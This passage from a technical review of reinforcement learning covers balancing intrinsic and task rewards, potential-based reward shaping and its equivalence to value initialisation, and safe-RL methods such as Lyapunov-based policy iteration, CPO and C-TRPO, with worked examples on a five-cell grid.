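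After each stretch of improving the mixed policy, the algorithm updates the multiplier with a step size η:

μ ← μ − η · [ J_task(π_mix) − J_task(π_task) ]

If the mixed policy earns less task return than the task policy, the bracket is negative and μ rises, which lowers β. If the mixed policy earns more, μ falls and the bonus has more influence.

Suppose the mixed policy in the five cells has learned to pace for empowerment while the task policy walks to the goal. The gap is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so μ keeps rising. Once μ passes 9, 1/(1 + μ) drops below 0.1 and walking to the goal becomes the better choice for the mixed policy.

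The correction depends on the task policy having found some reward. Until one of the policies does, both have a task return of zero, so the true gap is zero and only estimation errors can change μ. The first updates therefore depend on the starting value of μ, much as they would depend on a constant β. The constraint also has no safety term, so a mixed policy can satisfy it and still enter a hazard that the task reward ignores.

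In the grid world with the distracting corridor, EIPO earned more task return than RND and slightly more than an agent trained on the task reward alone, which may have missed the goal in some runs. The multiplier fell for about the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

### Results on 61 Atari games

Chen and colleagues then ran EIPO and its competitors on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per method and game. They used the same starting μ and step size throughout. To compute their main measure, the probability of improvement, they paired each run of one method with each run of another on the same game and counted how often the first scored higher, with a tie counting as half.

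Across all the games, RND had a 0.49 probability of beating PPO trained on the task reward alone (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so adding a novelty bonus at a fixed weight was no better than leaving it out. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of beating the same baseline (interval 0.62 to 0.67) and a 0.59 probability of beating the fading schedule.

The average for RND hides large gains and losses in individual games. The agent scored in Montezuma's Revenge only with the bonus, but in James Bond the bonus reduced its score by more than two-thirds.

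| Training method | Mean score, Montezuma's Revenge | Mean score, James Bond |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.2 | 13,416 |
| RND, constant β | 2,280 | 3,972 |
| RND, constant β, task reward rescaled | 2,500 | 13,474 |
| RND, fading β, task reward rescaled | 2,217 | 12,322 |
| Two policies kept close, no constraint on task return | 0 | 14,996 |
| EIPO | 2,485 | 15,352 |

EIPO did well in both games, but so did a constant weight when the task reward was divided by a running measure of its spread. Most of RND's shortfall in James Bond therefore came from a mismatch of reward scales, which could be corrected without varying β during training. The overall probabilities are stronger evidence for adjusting the weight during training than the results from these two games.

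The method without a constraint on task return helps isolate what EIPO adds. Like EIPO, it trains two policies, and it penalises the KL divergence between them. Relative to training on the task reward alone, it did no better over the 61 games than the rescaled constant weight, and it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Keeping the two policies similar was evidently not enough without the constraint.

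Chen and colleagues also examined separately 30 games in which RND had beaten the task reward alone. They scaled the scores so that PPO without a bonus got 1 and a random policy got 0. EIPO had the highest mean, 436, compared with 385 for RND. Both means are this large almost entirely because of Montezuma's Revenge, where PPO scored close to zero, so any success became a ratio in the thousands. The medians were 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND, so in a typical game where the bonus helped, EIPO's improvement over PPO was a little over half of RND's.

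Results vary more across individual games than the summary suggests. In Star Gunner, EIPO scored 50,798, compared with 21,036 for the task reward alone and 16,395 for RND. In Gopher, EIPO scored 4,929, below both the task reward alone (5,544) and RND (13,036).

The multiplier μ usually rose during training, which reduced the bonus's influence over time, as a fading schedule would. In some games μ fell. In Carnival, a late fall in μ coincided with a jump in the score. A schedule that only reduces the bonus could not have increased its relative weight in this way.

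EIPO was less reliable with a prediction-error bonus, the intrinsic curiosity module. In the game Kaboom!, the screen flashes in bright colours when the player dies, which produces a high bonus. EIPO reduced the resulting loss of score but did not eliminate it. It did poorly in Enduro, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its inability to switch the bonus off completely. It cannot do so because 1/(1 + μ) gets smaller as μ grows but never reaches zero.

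### Training on the task reward first

EIPO uses both signals from the start and changes their balance, whereas a reward curriculum changes the order in which they are introduced. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) studied simulated robots that were meant to complete a task and also to move in a certain way, for example with little effort or jerk. The reward terms for movement are computed from the robot's own actions and motion, but unlike a novelty bonus, they describe something the designers want in the final policy.

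The difficulty is that a robot can avoid all penalties on effort by standing still. If the penalties apply from the beginning, the agent may learn to do just that before it discovers how to complete the task. Freitag and colleagues therefore trained first on the task reward and added the behavioural terms later. They combined the two as

r = (1 − w) · r_task + w · r_behaviour

which, apart from scale, is a mixed reward with β = w/(1 − w). A w of 0.25 corresponds to a β of one-third, and a w of 0.5 to a β of 1.

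In the main experiments, the weight w stayed at zero until progress on the task levelled off. To detect this, the algorithm fitted a line to the recent task reward and waited until its slope was close to zero. The reward also had to be at least 1.5 times that of a random policy, because the curve is flat before learning begins too. The weight then increased linearly to its target over 200,000 steps.

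Freitag and colleagues tested this on 17 environments with two learning algorithms and three runs of each, and compared it with training the same algorithms on the full reward throughout. The average task reward on 12 control tasks rose from 0.419 to 0.594, and a mobile robot's success rate rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. On four tasks with a robot arm, success rose from 62.1% to 97.6% at w = 0.25. At w = 0.75, though, the arm almost never succeeded with either approach.

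The exact timing of the switch made little difference as long as the agent had time to learn the task first. Switching after 250,000 steps was worse than waiting longer, but better than using the full reward from the start. An instant change in w did nearly as well as a gradual one. Freitag and colleagues suggest that an instant change works because the task reward remains part of the full reward, which makes the two stages compatible enough.

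The agent also stores the task reward and the behavioural reward separately for every step. When it later learns from that step, it combines the two using the current weight w, so it can still use experience from the first stage in the second. This requires an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions an earlier policy chose.

To see what the reuse contributed, Freitag and colleagues deleted all stored data at the switch in two environments, with two runs each. The reward then fluctuated more. Resetting the neural networks instead of deleting the data disrupted training right after the switch. In both cases the agent recovered and reached similar final performance. This small experiment supports reuse as a way to steady the transition, but gives little sign that it improves final performance. The deletion was also a mild test, because w was still close to zero while the agent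 collected new data.

This order has a safety drawback that is easy to overlook in simulation. During the first stage, when the agent is least competent, nothing discourages jerky or forceful movement. In the mobile robot task, Freitag and colleagues left out a collision penalty because it mainly hindered exploration in their tests. They measured success and reward but did not report the number of collisions during training.

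### Adding guidance later

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, also began with the task reward alone, which the agent received only for reaching a goal. To help with the task, they later added a reward for getting closer to the goal. This added reward was potential-based, a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, so differences between the training orders reflect how the agent learned rather than a change in the best policy.

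Park and colleagues compared four arrangements: goal reward only, guidance throughout, guidance added later and guidance removed later. They added or removed the guidance after roughly a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training, and ran each version at least six times.

The clearest result came from a robot arm reaching for a target, which scored 0 with the goal reward alone and 64 with guidance throughout. Adding guidance after a quarter of training raised the score to 94. Starting with guidance and then removing it gave a score of 0 at all three switching times. Removing guidance is similar to fading out its weight, except that the weight drops suddenly, and here doing so after a quarter of training was too soon.

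The timing of the switch mattered more than it did for Freitag and colleagues. In the arm task, adding guidance after a twelfth or a sixth of training gave a score of about 66, hardly better than having it throughout. In a simulated lunar landing, the goal reward alone scored 143. Switching after a quarter of training scored 169, but switching after a sixth scored only 63, with very large differences between runs. Choosing the best of three switching times also gives the curriculum an advantage over arrangements that had only one version.

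Park and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader exploration before the guidance begins. In a maze, agents with guidance from the start took more direct routes and saw less of the surroundings. Park and colleagues also found that the best curriculum runs tended to end at flatter minima, where small changes to the network's parameters raise the training loss only slightly. But flatness alone is weak evidence of good learning, because the arm trained only on the goal reward had the flattest result and never learned the task.

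Whether the task reward should come before the other reward terms should depend on whether those terms make the first success easier or harder to reach. Freitag and colleagues say their curriculum works best when the agent can learn the task by itself and the other terms hinder it. By contrast, PPO finds almost no reward in Montezuma's Revenge without a bonus. Neither study shows that the task reward should always come first.

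### Learning or searching for the intrinsic reward

Tuning β accepts the intrinsic reward as given. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained the reward itself. Their intrinsic reward is the output of a neural network with parameters ψ. At each iteration the agent first makes an ordinary update on the mixed reward, which changes its policy parameters from θ to θ′. The algorithm then changes ψ in the direction that would have made this update better for the task:

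∇_ψ J_task = ∇_θ′ J_task · ∇_ψ θ′

The last factor measures how changing the intrinsic reward would have changed the new policy, and the factor before it measures how that policy change would affect task return.

This method outperformed the task reward alone in most, but not all, of the environments that Zheng and colleagues tested. They still had to choose β, and searched over six values between 0.003 and 0.05 in their Atari experiments. The method also needs some task reward to learn from. If the agent has found none, the intrinsic reward's estimated effect on task return is zero, so the intrinsic reward receives no useful correction.

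Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for an intrinsic reward by trying many candidates. The tasks were small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate gave the agent four "needs", which it could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. A need h_k starts each episode at 0.5, may grow over time, and falls when the matching event occurs. The intrinsic reward is the resulting fall in the weighted sum

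V(h) = Σ over needs of w_k · h_k²

For each need, the search varied its weight, how much an event reduced it, and how fast it grew back, for a total of 12 numbers per candidate. The mixing weight β stayed at 1.

An evolutionary algorithm and a random search each tried 120 candidate rewards. Metoyer trained PPO agents with every candidate on two tasks, retested the best ones, and kept one reward from each search. The final evaluation used 20 new runs per method and included a third task not used in the search. The score below is the success rate averaged over all of training, so fast learning and a good final policy both raise it.

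| Training reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| With novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| With reward from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| With reward from evolutionary search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| With earlier hand-designed reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

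Both searched rewards helped greatly on the tasks used to select them, and Metoyer found no difference between the two there in the planned tests. On the held-out task, the reward from the evolutionary search was clearly better than the other searched reward, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone, but only 4 of the 20 runs that used it reached a 90% success rate by the end of training. All 20 runs with the hand-designed reward reached that rate, but that reward had an advantage on this task because it counted only keys and the locked door. The evidence for transfer comes from one task, which resembles the other two.

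Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with the reward from the evolutionary search and added one action that had not existed during the search. This action reset all four needs to zero without penalty, and the intrinsic reward treated the reduction as if the agent had satisfied them. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Agents trained on the task reward alone scored 0.286, more than twice as high, although this comparison uses different sets of runs and was not one of the planned tests.

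The collapse is surprising because the reset could add very little to the agent's return. The total intrinsic return in an episode cannot exceed 0.64, and agents collected an average of 0.637 per episode with the reset and 0.592 without it. An agent could also have pressed the reset once, then solved the task and earned nearly all of both rewards. The intrinsic reward therefore probably did not cause the collapse by changing which policy is optimal.

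Another possible explanation is the structure of the reward. Normally, the agent earns 0.16 for the first pickup of an episode and 0.10 for the first time it operates a door, which draws it towards the steps it needs for the task. The needs behind these two rewards never return once they are met. After a reset, the agent gets nothing extra for picking up the key or opening the door for the rest of the episode, so the intrinsic reward no longer helps it find the solution.

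The agents' behaviour fits this account better than it fits a fixation on the reset. In the last tenth of training, they used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing randomly among the seven actions. Their policies also stayed close to random, with an entropy of 1.52 at the end of training, compared with 0.39 without the reset and 1.95 for random choice. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for the search, because the search can only reject a reward for weaknesses that appear in those environments.

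## Shaping rewards that act like a changed starting point

Most of the added rewards described so far can change which policy is best, so designers have to choose their weights carefully. Potential-based shaping has a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. It also affects early training because, under certain conditions, adding it to the task reward has the same effect as raising the agent's initial value estimates.

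### Why the added reward cancels out

The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that expresses how promising the state looks. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task reward plus a shaping reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed this form in 1999, after a well-known failure had shown the need for it. Randløv and Alstrøm had rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for progress towards a goal, and, according to Bahrpeyma, the agent learned to ride in circles and collect that reward repeatedly.

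To see why potential-based shaping prevents this, add up the shaping rewards over an episode of N moves, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the final state has zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and does not affect the policies' ranking.

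In the five-cell example, suppose cells 1, 2 and 3 have potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and both end cells have a potential of zero. These are the cells' values under a policy of always moving right, so this potential contains everything a designer could know about how good each cell is.

| Route from cell 2 | Task return | Total shaping, discounted | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (goal) | 0.900 | −0.9 | 0 |
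| 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 (detour, then goal) | 0.729 | −0.9 | −0.171 |
| 2, 1, 0 (hazard) | 0 | −0.9 | −0.900 |

The potential must be zero at the end of an episode. If a designer mistakenly gave cell 0 a potential of 2, walking into the hazard would have a shaped return of 0.72, higher than the return for walking to the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when an episode stops at a time limit, the state in which it stops also needs a potential of zero.

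### Two learners with the same updates

Q-learning is a simple method that keeps a table with one value for each action in each state. After every move it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and α is the learning rate. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note first published in 2003, compares two such learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping reward F. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

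The proof is by induction. At the beginning, neither table has changed. Suppose that after some number of moves every entry has changed by the same amount in both tables, so that the second learner's values are still exactly Φ(s) higher. On the next move, the second learner's bracket is

r + γ · [ max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

where Q is the first learner's table. The potential Φ(s′) comes out of the maximum because it is the same for every action. The expression then equals r + F(s, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which is the first learner's bracket. Both tables therefore change by the same amount again.

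With a learning rate of 0.5 and Q₀ = 0, the first learner's shaping reward for moving from cell 2 to cell 1 is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, so its estimate changes by half of that, −0.0855. The second learner gets no reward for the move, but its target is 0.9 × 0.81 and its starting value is 0.9, so its estimate changes by the same amount.

| Move, on its first try | Value with shaping | Value with a raised start | Change in both |
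|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0 → −0.0855 | 0.9 → 0.8145 | −0.0855 |
| 1 to 0 (hazard) | 0 → −0.405 | 0.81 → 0.405 | −0.405 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 → 0 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 (goal) | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 |

The result requires that the values be separate entries in a table and that both learners have the same experience. For the learners to keep behaving alike, their choice of action must also depend only on the differences between the values in a state. Wiewiora notes that almost all common rules meet this last condition, including choosing the highest-valued action, doing so with occasional random moves, and the softmax rule. A rule that chose actions in proportion to their values would not. Values of 0.1 and 0.3 would give the second action a 75% chance, but raising both by 0.9 would reduce that to 55%.

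### The first action is still a guess

Because Φ depends only on the state, it raises the values of all actions in that state equally. In cell 2, left and right both start at 0 for the shaped learner and at 0.9 for the other. Each learner has to choose between them at random, even though the potential describes the value of every cell perfectly. Both learners also have to choose at random in cell 1, where one of the two actions leads into the hazard.

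The potential starts to help after the first update. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher value, flips a coin when the values are equal, and updates after every move. Without shaping, it has a 50% chance of ending its first episode in the hazard. With shaping, the chance is about 31%, because an agent that steps left from cell 2 and returns safely has learned not to step left from there again.

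To make the first action safe, the starting values must differ between actions. If the table starts with 0.9 for moving right from cell 2 and 0.729 for moving left, the agent goes right immediately. Wiewiora and two colleagues extended shaping to potentials that depend on the action, written Φ(s, a). Forbes and colleagues explain that changing the reward alone is not enough with these potentials, because the guarantee holds only if the agent also adds Φ(s, a) back to its learned values. The agent can then use the potentials before it has received any reward. The other way to make the first action safe is to start from a policy that already avoids the hazard.

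### When the starting values do not match the potential

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the speed of learning still depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential, which makes the shaped reward zero for every optimal move and negative for all others.

When all action values started at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look attractive, so the agent has to test them all. With a start at −1, the agent can settle on a poor move because almost any action it has tried looks better than an untried one. Starting at 0 led to quick convergence, but performance took much longer to stabilise because untried actions looked as good as optimal ones. A slightly pessimistic start solved this. The paper gives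 its value as 0.01, although the paper's reasoning implies a value just below zero.

The same differences affect safety. With the five-cell potential and an agent that explores only when two values are equal, a start at −0.01 gives a 25% chance of ever entering the hazard, and a start at 0 gives a 50% chance. With a start at 1, the agent is certain to enter it at least once, because the untested move into cell 0 keeps its high value until the agent tries it.

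However, pessimistic starting values, meaning values below the optimal ones, can make an agent very slow to find a goal. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, whereas with optimistic values in a deterministic world it grows only polynomially. An optimistic agent finds the goal quickly by trying everything, which is acceptable only where a single mistake does little harm.

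Instead of changing the starting values, Müller and Kudenko shift the potential by a constant in every non-terminal state. The shift changes the reward for each ordinary move by

b = (1 − γ) · Q_init − r_step

where Q_init is the common starting value and r_step is the usual task reward per move. In grid tests where only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the shift matched the starting values.

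This shift cannot apply to terminal states because their potential must remain zero. In tests with a reward of −1 per step, this gave a large bonus to any move that ended the episode. Some runs converged quickly, while in others the agent kept returning to places where an earlier episode had run out of time.

This could become dangerous in the five-cell example. If each move carried a penalty of 1 and values started at 0, the matching shift would add 1 to each ordinary move and 10 to each move that ended an episode. The first fall from cell 1 would then *raise* the value of moving left there from 0 to about 4.1, and the agent would choose that move again on its next visit. The best policy would still be to walk to the goal, but the agent might enter the hazard many times before learning it.

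A potential can also mislead a learner when it is computed from records of other agents that could see something the learner could not. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) includes a test in which wind could blow the learner into lava. The records included an agent that took a risky route only when the air was still, but they did not show the wind. Potentials computed directly from these records made the risky route look good, and the learner was slow to give it up despite repeated penalties.

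Li and colleagues instead computed an upper limit on each state's true value, allowing for what the records left out. A learner that used these limits as potentials and started with values of zero found the best policy efficiently in all the lava worlds. They also proved that such potentials can reduce the total reward lost during learning. For some clearly poor actions, the bound on this loss grows with the fifth power of the episode length instead of the sixth. They measured lost reward and did not count how often the agent touched the lava.

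### Converting a novelty bonus

A novelty bonus is not normally a difference of potentials, and it depends on the agent's whole history. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), the method of Forbes and colleagues, converts it by letting the agent collect the bonus as usual and taking it back at the end of the episode. If F_t is the weighted bonus at step t and the episode has N steps, the converted reward is

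- F_t at every step before the last
- −Σ F_n / γ^(N−1−n) at the last step, summed over all earlier steps n

Dividing by powers of γ compensates for discounting, so the discounted sum of the converted rewards is exactly zero. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. Count-based bonuses and RND meet this condition, but empowerment does not.

A bonus that is later deducted in full can still guide learning because the agent responds to it long before learning that the total is zero. For the same reason, the conversion does not protect the agent from a hazard that looks attractive early on.

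With late deduction, the agent may learn that states near the end of an episode, including the goal, are bad if every ordinary step adds a bonus and the last step carries a large penalty. A normalised version therefore subtracts the running average bonus from each step, which brings the expected final penalty to zero.

Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in the key-and-door grid world DoorKey. The bonus was β divided by the number of times the agent had visited the state in that episode.

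| Training reward | Steps to converge, β = 0.005 | Final episode length, β = 0.005 | Steps to converge, β = 0.025 | Final episode length, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2.95 million | 35.9 | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, not normalised | 2.29 million | 37.1 | did not converge | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |

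The tests with the smaller β used a discount factor of 0.99 and those with the larger β used 0.995, so β was not the only difference between them. Normalised PBIM helped most where the ordinary bonus often changed which policy was best. The ordinary bonus was slightly faster where it rarely did so, perhaps because the agent with normalised PBIM learned too soon that its bonus would cancel out.

In a grid world with a cliff, agents trained with ordinary RND or unnormalised PBIM did not reach the goal, while agents trained with normalised PBIM did as well as those trained on the task reward alone. With a longer cliff, agents using normalised PBIM earned significantly more over ten runs than those using the task reward alone, but agents with all three rewards still typically explored and then fell off.

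*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (2024)* extends the conversion to a wider class of methods. In one family, the algorithm takes each bonus back after a fixed delay instead of at the end of the episode. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed why to shorten that delay in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, where they tried these methods with RND on Montezuma's Revenge. With γ = 0.99, taking back a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000. Agents trained with PBIM never earned any task reward, although they ran each version only once. Of the delays they tried, one step worked best, but it still did significantly worse than ordinary RND over ten runs.

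Another experiment used a bonus that faded to zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero. The score never recovered, even though the task reward alone determined the best policy once the bonus was gone.

Their own method, ADOPS, corrects the bonus only when it would change whether an action looks better or worse than the current policy's average, rather than making the bonus cancel. To do this, it estimates each action's task value and intrinsic value. In the five-cell novelty example with β = 1, the 25th trip right was worth 1.28 and the first trip left 1.90. If the policy goes right 90% of the time, its average mixed value is 1.34. Going left is worse than average for the task but better in the mixture, so ADOPS deducts slightly more than 0.56 from its bonus. It adds 0.06 to the bonus for going right, which is better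 than average for the task but worse in the mixture.

This correction depends on accurate value estimates, which an agent lacks at the start. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried a version that begins with the ordinary bonus and phases in the correction during training. Over 20 runs, this version scored significantly higher than ordinary RND (p = 0.038). But its early updates still use the uncorrected novelty bonus, so it doesn't reduce risk-taking then.

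Converted bonuses also fall outside Wiewiora's result, which assumes that Φ stays fixed. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a potential can change over time and still preserve the best policy if each shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. They also showed that no choice of starting values can reproduce the effect of such a reward. Bahrpeyma warns that if an algorithm stores experience and later updates only one of the two potentials in a stored step, the terms no longer cancel.

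### Where neural networks break the equivalence

Deep Q-learning replaces the table of values for each state and action with a neural network, and adjusts the network's shared parameters by gradient descent (*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, 2025). An update for one state therefore changes the values of others.

The equivalence still holds if the designer adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term that training cannot change, and adds the same term to the separate network that estimates the next state's value. The errors and gradients then match those of a network trained with F. But designers usually initialise a network by training it beforehand until its output is close to Φ. That network has different parameters from an untrained one, so the same error changes its values differently. Later updates can also overwrite what it learned about states the agent has not visited recently,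 whereas a shaping reward supplies the information again on every move.

A network's starting values are also harder to control. Müller and Kudenko sampled untrained networks for two standard control tasks and found that most values lay between −1 and 1. Training could also change the values of states the agent had never visited. They therefore adjusted the potential only for the constant reward per step. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step, shaping with a shift of zero or below improved learning, while a positive shift left performance close to zero. In Mountain Car, where each step costs 1, only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably, and 1 worked best. The direction of the adjustment carried over to networks, at least in these two small tasks.

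Policy-gradient methods such as PPO separate the policy from the value estimates. Adding F to the reward changes the one-step advantage estimate from r + γV(s′) − V(s) to

r + γ[V(s′) + Φ(s′)] − [V(s) + Φ(s)]

which is the estimate the agent would make if its value function started higher by Φ. The policy itself starts where it would have started anyway.

The potential also does not remove errors already in the value network. In the earlier example with an untrained value network, stepping left from cell 2 had an estimated advantage of 0.45. The shaping reward lowers this to 0.279, which still has the wrong sign. With a learning rate of 1, one update on that step raises the probability of moving left from 0.50 to 0.53, compared with 0.56 without shaping.

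## Why safe learning methods ask for a safe initial policy

The initial policy determines an agent's first actions before any learning occurs, so a shaping reward cannot make them safe. Methods that aim for safety throughout training therefore usually begin with a policy that meets the cost limit, then restrict each update so that the next policy meets it too.

### An argument by induction

Call the initial policy π₀ and the policies that follow it π₁, π₂ and so on. The argument for safety during training has two premises:

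- π₀ meets the cost limit.
- Whenever a policy meets the limit, the update turns it into another policy that meets the limit.

Since π₀ is safe, π₁ is safe, and since π₁ is safe, π₂ is safe. The same reasoning applies to every later policy.

The induction needs a safe initial policy as its base case. In the five-cell example, the coin-flipping agent ends in the hazard half the time. If the limit is 0.1, its policy is unsafe, so a rule about what happens to safe policies does not apply to it. A different kind of update might bring the policy within the limit, but the agent has to run the unsafe policy to collect data for that update.

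The weighted-cost method, which multiplies the cost by an adjustable weight and subtracts it from the reward, lacks the second premise. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this method makes the policy safe only in the long run and offers little protection during training. A safe initial policy can therefore become unsafe after one update.

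Even when both premises hold, it follows only that each policy stays within the limit. If the limit is an average of 0.1 per episode, an agent that runs 100 episodes with each of 1,500 policies could still end up in the hazard 15,000 times. Kushwaha and colleagues note that when a limit must hold at every step, designers often add an external filter that checks each action.

### Turning an unused budget into slack

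Chow and colleagues construct an update that satisfies the second premise. Their algorithm, safe policy iteration, starts each round by evaluating the current policy. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the current policy has an expected cost of 0.04 per episode, with an average episode length of 20 steps. That leaves 0.06 of the budget unused.

The algorithm next spreads this amount over the episode as slack, the extra cost that the new policy may risk at each step:

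slack per step = (limit − current expected cost) / expected number of steps = (0.10 − 0.04) / 20 = 0.003

This formula gives every state the same slack. The paper also has a version that maximizes the total slack, which puts all of it in the state the current policy visits least.

From the slack, the algorithm computes a budget for each state:

L(s) = expected remaining cost from s + 0.003 × expected remaining steps from s

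Both expectations are taken under the current policy. L is a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory that usually tracks the energy a system loses as it settles. At the start of the episode, L is 0.04 + 0.003 × 20 = 0.10, which equals the limit.

The last step improves the policy. In every state, the algorithm chooses the action probabilities with the best expected task return among those that satisfy

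c(s) + expected L(s′) ≤ L(s)

where c(s) is the cost in the current state and s′ is the next state. The cost now, plus the budget for what follows, must not exceed the budget the agent has. Applying this inequality to each step of the episode in turn shows that the new policy's total expected cost is at most L at the start, which is 0.10. An action that prolongs the episode also uses up slack, because L rises with the number of steps remaining.

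At a junction, the current policy might always take the long way round, while a shortcut leads to states whose L is 0.06 higher on average. Taking the shortcut with probability x raises the expected L by 0.06x, so a slack of 0.003 limits x to at most 0.05. The algorithm then evaluates the new policy and repeats. If the new policy has a cost of 0.07 and takes 15 steps, the next slack is (0.10 − 0.07)/15 = 0.002. Once the cost reaches 0.10, the slack is zero, and no update may increase the expected cost from any state.

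Chow and colleagues prove three properties of safe policy iteration. If the current policy meets the limit, so does the next one. For any starting state, the expected task return never falls. The policies also converge if the algorithm adds regularising terms that give both the slack calculation and the policy update a single best solution. All three properties require a safe initial policy and exact values, which the algorithm can compute only with an accurate model of the environment. None of them guarantees that the final policy is the best safe one.

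One experiment used a 25-by-25 grid where the agent had to reach a goal while passing through obstacles at most five times on average. Given full knowledge of the grid and a cautious initial policy, safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and performed well however dense the obstacles were. The weighted-cost method began to exceed the limit as the obstacles became denser.

Versions with neural networks had to learn the same task from experience, starting from a random policy. Once they found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe, but the agent had no such protection before then. This supports the second premise even when values are approximate, although only in a small simulated world.

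### When the update relies on estimates

A learning agent has to estimate costs from its own episodes, so every method weakens its safety guarantee in some way. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) extend the Lyapunov approach to continuous actions, such as the speed of a robot's wheels. They claim safety throughout training only if one ignores the neural networks' errors, which they address by adding a safeguard update that lowers the cost.

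*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) gives a probabilistic guarantee that updating a safe policy produces another safe policy. Its algorithm, RL-SGF, looks for the policy change that most improves the task return, subject to a cautious estimate of its effect on the cost. The designer chooses the probability in advance, and the guarantee holds if the agent runs enough episodes before the update. The agent needs the most episodes when the policy is close to the cost limit and the update is small, because a slight error can then push the next policy over the limit.

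Even when each update is very likely to be safe, the chance that every update in training is safe can be low. If each of 100 updates independently has a 99% chance of keeping the policy safe, the chance that all of them do is 37%. The required number of episodes grows only logarithmically as the permitted failure probability shrinks. By the paper's formula, with all else equal, 95% confidence in all of 1,500 updates requires at most about three times as many episodes per update as 95% confidence in one.

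Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, also works best from a safe policy. Its guarantee permits some excess over the cost limit at each update, so even with exact estimates it turns a safe policy into one that is only nearly safe. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, report that in practice CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit. They attribute this to noisy cost estimates and to the constraint affecting the update only when the policy is already near the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, CPO switches to updates that only reduce cost.

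Their own method, C-TRPO, builds the limit into the measure of distance between policies. To the KL divergence it adds a barrier term that excludes every policy beyond the limit from the trust region. With a logarithmic barrier, one of the forms they propose, the added distance is

log(m / m′) − (m − m′) / m

where m is the current policy's margin below the limit and m′ is the new policy's margin. From a cost of 0.04 with a limit of 0.10, moving to a cost of 0.07 adds a distance of 0.19. Moving to 0.094 adds 1.40, and moving to exactly 0.10 adds an infinite distance.

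C-TRPO would never violate the cost limit if it started from a safe policy and computed each update exactly. But an exact update requires the true cost of policies that the agent has not yet run. The practical algorithm estimates that cost, and an error can push the policy outside the safe region, where the distance is no longer defined. C-TRPO then reduces only the cost until it is some margin below the limit. In the experiments by Milosevic and colleagues, the cost had to fall to 80% of the limit.

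The C-TRPO paper compares the method with nine others on eight simulated tasks, with five runs of each. C-TRPO finished within the limit, with returns close to the best. During training, its policies exceeded the limit by less in total than those of the other high-return methods. P3O, a method that penalises cost, had even less total excess but earned less reward.

### Expanding a region of safe states

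The same inductive argument can apply to states instead of policies. The agent starts with a seed, a small set of states already known to be safe, and adds a new state only when its data show that the state is safe. Chow and colleagues describe earlier work in which a Lyapunov function guarantees that an exploring agent can return to a known region. ActSafe, a more recent method, combines a safe seed with a reward for exploring where its model is uncertain.

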